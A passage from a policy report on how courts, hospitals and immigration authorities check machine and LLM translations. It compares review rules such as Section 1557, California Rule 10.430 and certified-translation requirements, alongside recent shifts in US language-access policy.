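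An omission would have been much harder for the judge to notice. If YR had also written that the appellant left the Brotherhood in 2014, and ChatGPT had dropped that sentence, the English letter would still have read well and the judge would have had no reason to ask about the missing sentence.

Other recent British guidance is mainly about problems other than translation errors. *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, told judges to be vigilant about forged documents after cases that involved fake bank statements and birth certificates. The tribunal added that suspected use of AI is not in itself a sign of fraud, and that AI tools can help people without lawyers. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal said that lawyers must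 make sure their legal arguments are accurate. A translation can still leave something out even when the original letter is genuine and the lawyer's arguments are sound.

### What a court would need to test a translation

A court needs the source as well as the translation. For YR's letter, the source is the Arabic original. For a roadside stop, the court needs both the officer's English question and the Spanish on the screen, which a photograph could preserve. For speech, it needs the recording, because a transcript may already contain errors.

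Someone also has to read the original text. The Professional Interpreter reports that Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker in October 2017 after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The original post was available, but reportedly no Arabic-speaking officer read it before the arrest. Police released him after several hours.

The court should know which tool and version produced the translation, and when. If the tool was a chatbot, the court also needs the user's instructions. YR said that ChatGPT had only translated his letter, and the saved conversation could have confirmed this or shown that he had asked for something more persuasive. Translating the text again is a poor substitute for the original record, because the company may have changed the model and an LLM can give different answers to the same request.

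Finally, a qualified translator with no stake in the case should compare the two versions, starting from the source so that missing content is easier to find. The judge could ask for a full check of a short witness letter, or of the disputed passages in a long file, without having every document retranslated. Formal rules on translated filings, covered in the next section, can require some of this before a hearing.

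Police can avoid much of the problem by preparing the question in advance. The judge in *Ramirez-Mendoza* described an accurately translated consent form, which the driver reads and signs, as the apparent gold standard. A translator can check such a form once, and the court can later see exactly what the driver read. But the same judge cited an earlier case in which language mistakes made the form nonsensical and the court found no consent. A written form also does not help a driver who cannot read, for whom an interpreter on the phone would be safer.

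## Rules that require a human to review machine translation

Courts usually examine a machine translation only after someone disputes it. Some rules are meant to catch errors earlier by requiring a person to check or vouch for a translation before anyone relies on it. These rules differ in which texts they cover, who checks the translation, whether they apply to live speech and what happens when someone breaks them.

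The table compares four American rules and one set of guidance for courts. HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services, and USCIS runs the asylum offices.

| Rule or guidance | Texts covered | Who must check | Live speech | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule, for health care | Critical or complex texts, and any where accuracy is essential | A qualified human translator | Yes, according to HHS | Federal investigation and remedies, sometimes a lawsuit |
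| National Center for State Courts guidance | Court forms, filings and legal information | A professional legal translator | No machines in the courtroom, few uses outside it | Nothing, because it is only advice |
| California Rule 10.430 | Material made with generative AI | The judge or staff member who uses it | Not specifically | Mainly a matter for the court as employer |
| 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3), for USCIS | Foreign-language documents filed with the agency | A translator who certifies the translation | No | USCIS can disregard the document |
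| 8 CFR 1003.33, for immigration courts | Foreign-language documents filed with the court | A translator who certifies the translation | No | The judge can disregard the document |

### Three triggers in health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform law, bans discrimination in health care on several grounds, including national origin. HHS published the current rule under Section 1557 in the Federal Register (2024). The rule applies to almost every hospital, clinic and health insurer in the country and is the first version to deal with machine translation.

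A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A translator must review a machine translation if the text meets any one of the three conditions. "Take one tablet twice a day" is simple and literal, but it needs review because accuracy is essential. Discharge instructions will often meet all three conditions. The opening hours of the hospital café probably meet none, and in such cases HHS only recommends warning patients that the translation may contain errors.

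Some commenters on the draft rule wanted a translator to check every machine translation. One pointed to a state health department whose website described the COVID-19 vaccine as "not required" in English but "not necessary" in Spanish. Insurers and some providers replied that machine translation could reduce costs. HHS settled on the three triggers for human review as a compromise between convenience and risk.

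The triggers are easier to apply to a hospital's own letters than to messages from patients. The rule does not limit them to translation out of English. But like the detention staff described earlier, a nurse who receives a message in Somali cannot tell whether it is critical until someone translates it.

### Who counts as a qualified translator

A qualified translator must have shown proficiency in writing and understanding English and at least one other language. The translator must follow accepted professional ethics, including confidentiality, and be able to translate accurately and impartially "without changes, omissions, or additions". HHS does not require a particular exam or licence and lets each hospital decide how to test these skills.

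That flexibility helps with languages that have few certified translators, but it also lets a hospital set an easy test. A vendor that advertises human review does not satisfy the rule unless its reviewers meet the definition.

The rule does not specify how to review a translation. A translator could read the Somali for style without comparing each sentence with the English, and the hospital could still say that someone had reviewed it. But a separate clause requires language help to be accurate and timely, and HHS says that incomplete translations may breach it. A translated asthma plan that omits the line about medicines could therefore break the rule even after a review.

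### Machine interpreting under the health rule

The rule describes machine translation as text-based, "sometimes with an option for audio input or output". HHS says this covers speech as well as writing. The rule therefore applies to a voice app that transcribes what a patient says, translates it and reads the translation aloud. However, a translator cannot review a spoken sentence before the other person hears it.

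HHS deals with this problem only for emergencies. If an ambulance crew has to treat someone urgently and has no other language help, using a translation app may be reasonable while someone finds a qualified interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the app's translation as soon as practicable. Under the same rule, untrained bystanders may also interpret in an emergency, but the interpreter who takes over must confirm or add to what they said.

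A later check can correct the patient's record or prompt a call to the ward, but it cannot undo treatment the crew has already given. It also works properly only if the app has saved both the recording and the transcript.

Outside emergencies, a hospital that has to provide interpreting must offer a qualified interpreter, defined as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in both languages and follows interpreters' ethics. An app cannot easily meet that definition. Patients may turn the interpreter down, so someone who prefers an app can probably use one. But a hospital that gave patients only LingualAI for routine conversations would probably break the rule, however good the app's Spanish is.

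### Is the health rule still enforced?

The machine translation clause was still in force in late 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. In June 2026, HHS announced that it would continue to enforce the rest, including the protection against discrimination based on national origin. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) also limits the change to the provisions the court struck down.

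HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints case by case and gives substantial weight to how important the communication was to the patient. If it finds discrimination, it can require a hospital to remedy the effects, including for former patients. A hospital that refuses can ultimately lose federal funding. Patients can also sue in certain circumstances (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025, *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*). The rule sets no fixed penalty for handing out an unreviewed translation.

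A change to a related law has made enforcement less certain. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin by organisations that receive federal money. HHS's rules under Title VI used to cover disparate impact, which means treating everyone alike in a way that harms one group more than others. For example, a hospital might give every family the same instructions in English.

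Since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, individuals have been able to sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could still act on disparate impact, but in July 2026 HHS removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules. The department said the old provisions went beyond the law and encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to avoid trouble. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, HHS made the change without asking for public comment beforehand.

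HHS's announcement does not mention Section 1557 or language help. The Section 1557 rule refers to the Title VI rules for its general bans, so it has probably lost some protection against disparate impact as well. The Section 1557 rule states the duty to review machine translations directly, so that duty does not depend on the reference to Title VI. But HHS based the rule's language duties on the ban on national-origin discrimination, so a hospital accused of skipping a review could argue that it was trying to save time and did not intend to discriminate.

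HHS has shown little public sign of enforcing the language duties. In December 2024, its civil rights office wrote to remind providers to translate important documents and provide free interpreters, the American Hospital Association reported. The press releases HHS lists for the office from March to July 2026 cover subjects such as ransomware, disability and conscience laws, but none announces a case about patients with limited English. This is only weak evidence of inactivity, because the office may have settled complaints without announcing them.

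### Guidance for state courts

The main advice for American state courts is stricter about live speech than the health rule. Spulak's *Machine Translation* (2025), written for the National Center for State Courts, says courts should never use machine translation in courtroom interactions or to explain legal procedure. Courts may use it to draft forms, instructions and transcripts if a professional legal translator reviews the drafts.

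Outside the courtroom, staff may use a machine translation tool for brief exchanges if no interpreter or bilingual colleague is available. Acceptable uses include giving directions to the bathroom, referring someone to another service and finding out what kind of help a person needs. Spulak warns that even directions can have legal consequences. Someone who gets a wrong answer to "Where can I file court paperwork?" may miss a deadline.

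The guidance asks courts to train staff to recognise when a simple question has become complicated. Before using a tool, courts should explain the risks in a professionally translated notice and get the visitor's consent. They should also save the tool's input and output so that someone can investigate a complaint. These steps would have helped the California clerks who used CA Court Translator.

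Courts should decide which languages a tool may handle, because accuracy varies widely between languages. Spulak cites a 2021 study of medical discharge instructions in which Google Translate was 94% accurate in Spanish, 82% in Chinese, 68% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. The figures are for an old system and a different kind of text, but they are a good reason not to approve a tool for every language just because it works well in Spanish.

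Machine translation can get even simple legal words wrong. The Center's staff watched one court's pilot repeatedly translate "court" as a place to play sport. Visitors were confused, and the court's staff did not understand why because they could not read the translation. Spulak suggests that courts consider systems trained on their own terminology, but would still have a person review the output.

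The Center also asked state language managers whether their courts used machine translation. Of the 11 who replied, one said yes, and that state used it only for English captions. CA Court Translator was still running when the guidance appeared in 2025, so California either did not reply or did not count its app. The survey therefore does not reliably show how many clerks use translation tools.

This is guidance, so a court can ignore it without penalty, but a court that gives someone a harmful translation may still violate civil rights law or the person's right to a fair hearing.

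Wisconsin legislators, by contrast, have proposed bills that would allow AI interpreting in court. Translators have objected. A judge who speaks only English could not tell if an AI interpreter left out part of a witness's answer.

### California's rule on generative AI

California's Rule 10.430 is binding on judges and court staff who use generative AI, but it was not written specifically for translation. The August 2026 letter from California Rural Legal Assistance and other groups describes the rule and a related standard, 10.80, which together direct judges and staff to verify accuracy, correct errors and hallucinations, and keep confidential information out of public AI systems.

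An LLM translator generates text in response to a prompt, so a clerk who uses ChatGPT to translate a notice is using generative AI in the ordinary sense. Whether NMT systems count is less clear. They also generate text, but developers train them for one task, and people usually mean other tools by "generative AI". The advocates ask for "comparable protections" for all translation tools rather than relying on the rule to cover them already.

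That distinction is becoming harder for staff to apply. According to the letter, Google has begun adding its LLM, Gemini, to Google Translate. A clerk who used the app last year could now be using a different kind of system without knowing it.

Even when the rule applies, it makes the user responsible for checking the text and does not specifically require a translator. A clerk who reads no Punjabi cannot check a Punjabi notice. To follow the rule, the clerk would have to find someone who reads Punjabi or stop using the tool. California has cancelled its planned AI translation service for court counters, but this problem will remain wherever staff use an LLM to translate written notices.

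State civil rights law may offer more protection. Section 11135 of the California Government Code requires state-funded programmes to provide full and equal access regardless of national origin. Its regulations mention interpreters, multilingual staff and written materials in other languages as ways to do this. These regulations would still apply if federal rules became weaker. The passages quoted in the letter do not address whether unreviewed machine translation is good enough.

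### Certified translations in immigration cases

US immigration rules do not mention machine translation, but they require a person to vouch for each translation. Under 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3), anyone who sends USCIS a document in a foreign language must include a full English translation. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate, and that he or she is competent to translate from that language into English.

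The immigration courts have a similar rule, 8 CFR 1003.33. The translator must sign a statement of competence and certify that the translation is "true and accurate to the best of the translator's abilities". Unlike the USCIS rule, this one does not use the word "complete". The USCIS wording is a clearer reminder to check for omissions, although a translation that leaves out half a letter is hardly accurate.

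Machine translation alone cannot satisfy either rule, because an app cannot certify that it is competent to translate. An applicant who knows no English cannot honestly certify the app's output either. But someone who reads both languages well may use a machine for the first draft, compare it with the source, correct it and sign the certification. Neither rule requires the signer to hold a professional qualification or disclose the software, and neither prevents a friend or relative from signing.

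The daughter who checked the translation of her father's Arabic letter in the British case *AA* could therefore have certified it in the United States if she was competent in both languages. Her check missed a sentence of leftover chat from ChatGPT. A signature makes the signer responsible for the translation but does not prove that they compared every line.

USCIS or the judge can disregard a document if the certificate is missing. But if a certified translation omits a sentence, the error may go unnoticed unless someone who reads both languages compares it with the source. The filing rules at least require both versions to be in the same file, so a later reader can make that comparison.

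For statements written directly in English, the immigration courts' practice manual requires a certificate of interpretation when the person making the statement does not understand English. An interpreter must certify that someone read the statement to the person in a language they understand, and that the person understood it before signing. A careful reading would give an applicant a chance to notice that "I" had become "we".

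These rules apply only to what people file. They do not require a translator to check machine translations that officers use to read someone's social media posts or talk with people in detention.

### England and the European Union

The civil courts of England and Wales also rely on certification. Under Practice Direction 32, a party that wants to use a witness statement in another language must have it translated and file both the original and the translation. The translator must certify that the translation is accurate. The court can then compare the two texts, but the rule, like the American filing rules, contains no instructions for checking a machine's draft.

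Directive 2010/64/EU gives people suspected or accused of a crime in the European Union a right to translations of essential documents. The translations must be good enough to protect the fairness of the proceedings, and the person must be able to complain if they are not. The directive does not require any particular translation method, so a machine translation could meet this standard. However, a defendant who cannot read the source may not know that a translation is inadequate.

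The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the tools themselves. It classes many of the AI systems that authorities use to help examine asylum claims as high-risk, and requires human oversight of them. But it exempts systems that do only preparatory work with little influence on the decision, and its introductory text gives "AI systems used for translation of initial documents" as an example.

The exemption makes sense for a tool that helps an official sort incoming letters. It is harder to defend if the official then uses the same translation to judge whether someone is telling the truth, because a wrong pronoun or a missing date can determine the answer. The exemption's scope will depend largely on what counts as an "initial" document. The Act's human oversight requirement also differs from review by a translator, because the person overseeing an AI system may not read the applicant's language.

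### Washington's change of direction

For years, federal officials told organisations that receive federal money not to rely on machine translation alone. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act does not mention translation, but in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) the Supreme Court held that a school system had violated it by failing to help pupils who did not speak English. Federal agencies later issued guidance on what organisations should do for people with limited English.

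Spulak quotes 2011 advice from the Justice Department that strongly discouraged unreviewed machine translation, even with a disclaimer. The department has also limited machine translation in settlements. According to California Rural Legal Assistance and the other groups, a 2024 agreement with Cherry Creek School District in Colorado defined translation as the work of a human translator. Fort Bend County in Texas agreed not to rely solely on automatic translation for written materials. These settlements bind only the organisations that signed them.

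In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It cancelled a 2000 order requiring federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In April the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance for organisations that receive its funding, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

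The Department of Justice issued new instructions in July 2025. *Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump's Executive Order* says the department will lead an effort to "minimize non-essential multilingual services" and put more money into teaching English. It argues that the old policy strained federal resources and made it harder for new Americans to integrate. The department's memo to agencies, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), adds that many people had read the 2000 order as requiring more translation than the law did.

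The memo also told agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Responsible use could include human review, so this does not necessarily contradict the earlier advice. But an agency trying to cut costs may be tempted to skip the review, especially for languages that few of its clients speak.

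The department suspended LEP.gov, the federal website that had collected guidance on language help. It told agencies to update their plans within 180 days, the Washington Examiner reported, and promised practical guidelines on when help in other languages remained necessary. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its 2011 guidance for organisations it funds, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026).

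Supporters of language assistance say the order is narrower than its title suggests. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that the order and memo apply only to federal agencies and do not change the duties of hospitals, states or other recipients of federal money. That is a fair reading of the order, but later changes do affect those recipients.

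In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). The change affects state courts that receive the department's funding, among other organisations. The department also no longer treats language as interchangeable with national origin, the National Law Review reports. Together, these changes make it harder to show that a court has discriminated by giving everyone an English form or an unchecked machine translation.

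People can still try to prove intent. The advocates' letter cites *Almendares v. Palmer*, in which a federal court in Ohio held in 2003 that a food stamp programme's failure to translate its materials could amount to intentional discrimination. But showing that an organisation meant to discriminate is usually harder than showing that its policy left people without information.

Other federal bodies still call for human review. According to the letter, a December 2025 guide from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, advises against using machine translation without qualified review. In May 2026 the US Commission on Civil Rights, a bipartisan body that investigates and advises but has no enforcement power, issued a report on people with limited English. The report, according to the letter, says human reviewers are needed whenever organisations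 use machine translation or AI.

The Commission also recommends a two-step process in which stakeholders or a qualified proofreader check that a translation is accurate and sounds appropriate. This process can catch omissions only if at least one of those people reads the source text.

Congress could settle some of these questions by law. *H.R. 7223* (2026), a House bill to improve access to federal services for people with limited English, went to a committee in January 2026.

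### Banning, reviewing or permitting machine translation

People who want strict rules point out that those who rely on a machine translation usually can't check it. A hospital can ask a patient to consent to an app, and a court can print a disclaimer on its website, but the reader still won't know which sentence is wrong. The strictest position is to ban machine translation for anything important. A review requirement lets institutions keep some of the speed of machine translation, if they can find a translator.

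Review takes less time than translating from scratch, but it is rarely instant. In the Boston hospital study, correcting a Spanish draft of about 75 words took nine minutes. If time is proportional to length, Seattle's median set of 243 words would take about 29 minutes to correct and 53 minutes to translate from scratch. Half an hour may be manageable in the afternoon if a Spanish translator works at the hospital, but impossible at night or in a language that requires an outside translator.

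Delay can also violate the health rule, which requires language help to be timely as well as accurate. HHS sets no time limit but says help should come early enough to avoid effectively denying someone a service. Seattle's old practice of mailing translations days later shows how hard it can be to provide timely help.

How much harm a strict ban does depends on the language. Suppose a hospital's translators can review instructions for only 60 of every 100 families before they go home. The hospital must either give the other 40 unreviewed machine translations or leave them with English. The next table applies the rates of clinically impactful errors from the Seattle study to those 40 families. (The 60 and 40 are invented.)

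| Language | Families who receive at least one such error | Families who receive none |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | About 9 | About 31 |
| Vietnamese | About 33 | About 7 |
| Chinese | About 35 | About 5 |
| Somali | About 39 | About 1 |

For the Spanish-speaking families, a complete ban might well do more harm than good, especially if they cannot read English and have no one to help them. For the Somali-speaking families, the errors a ban prevented would far outnumber the good translations it withheld. A hospital should not base its policy on these figures alone, because they come from an NMT system of about 2024 and count a delay in care the same as a serious injury.

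Section 1557 does not make this distinction. Whether it requires review depends on the text, so a dose needs review whether the language is Spanish or Somali. A uniform rule is easier to follow and does not require a hospital to prove that a particular system is safe in a particular language. The drawback is that a hospital must still have these texts reviewed even if its system is nearly as accurate as its human translators.

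Hospitals can reduce review time by checking standard text in advance. Most of Seattle's instructions came from templates. If a translator spends 29 minutes checking a Spanish template that 100 families receive, the check takes under 20 seconds per family. At discharge, only the parts a doctor writes for one child then need checking. Courts can do the same with forms and common answers, and police with consent questions.

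People can still get help where unreviewed translation is banned. An interpreter on the phone can read the English instructions aloud in the family's language while the family takes notes, and a reviewed copy can follow. The health rule requires discharge papers to include a notice that free language help is available, in English and at least the 15 languages most common among people with limited English in the state. People who cannot read the instructions may at least learn from this notice whom to ask.

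A rule requiring prior review, such as the one the California advocates proposed, amounts to a ban on machine translation in live conversations. If staff cannot reach an interpreter, they have to choose between an imperfect app and gestures. HHS's approach to emergencies is sensible because it lets staff use the app but requires them to keep looking for an interpreter and have someone check what was said.
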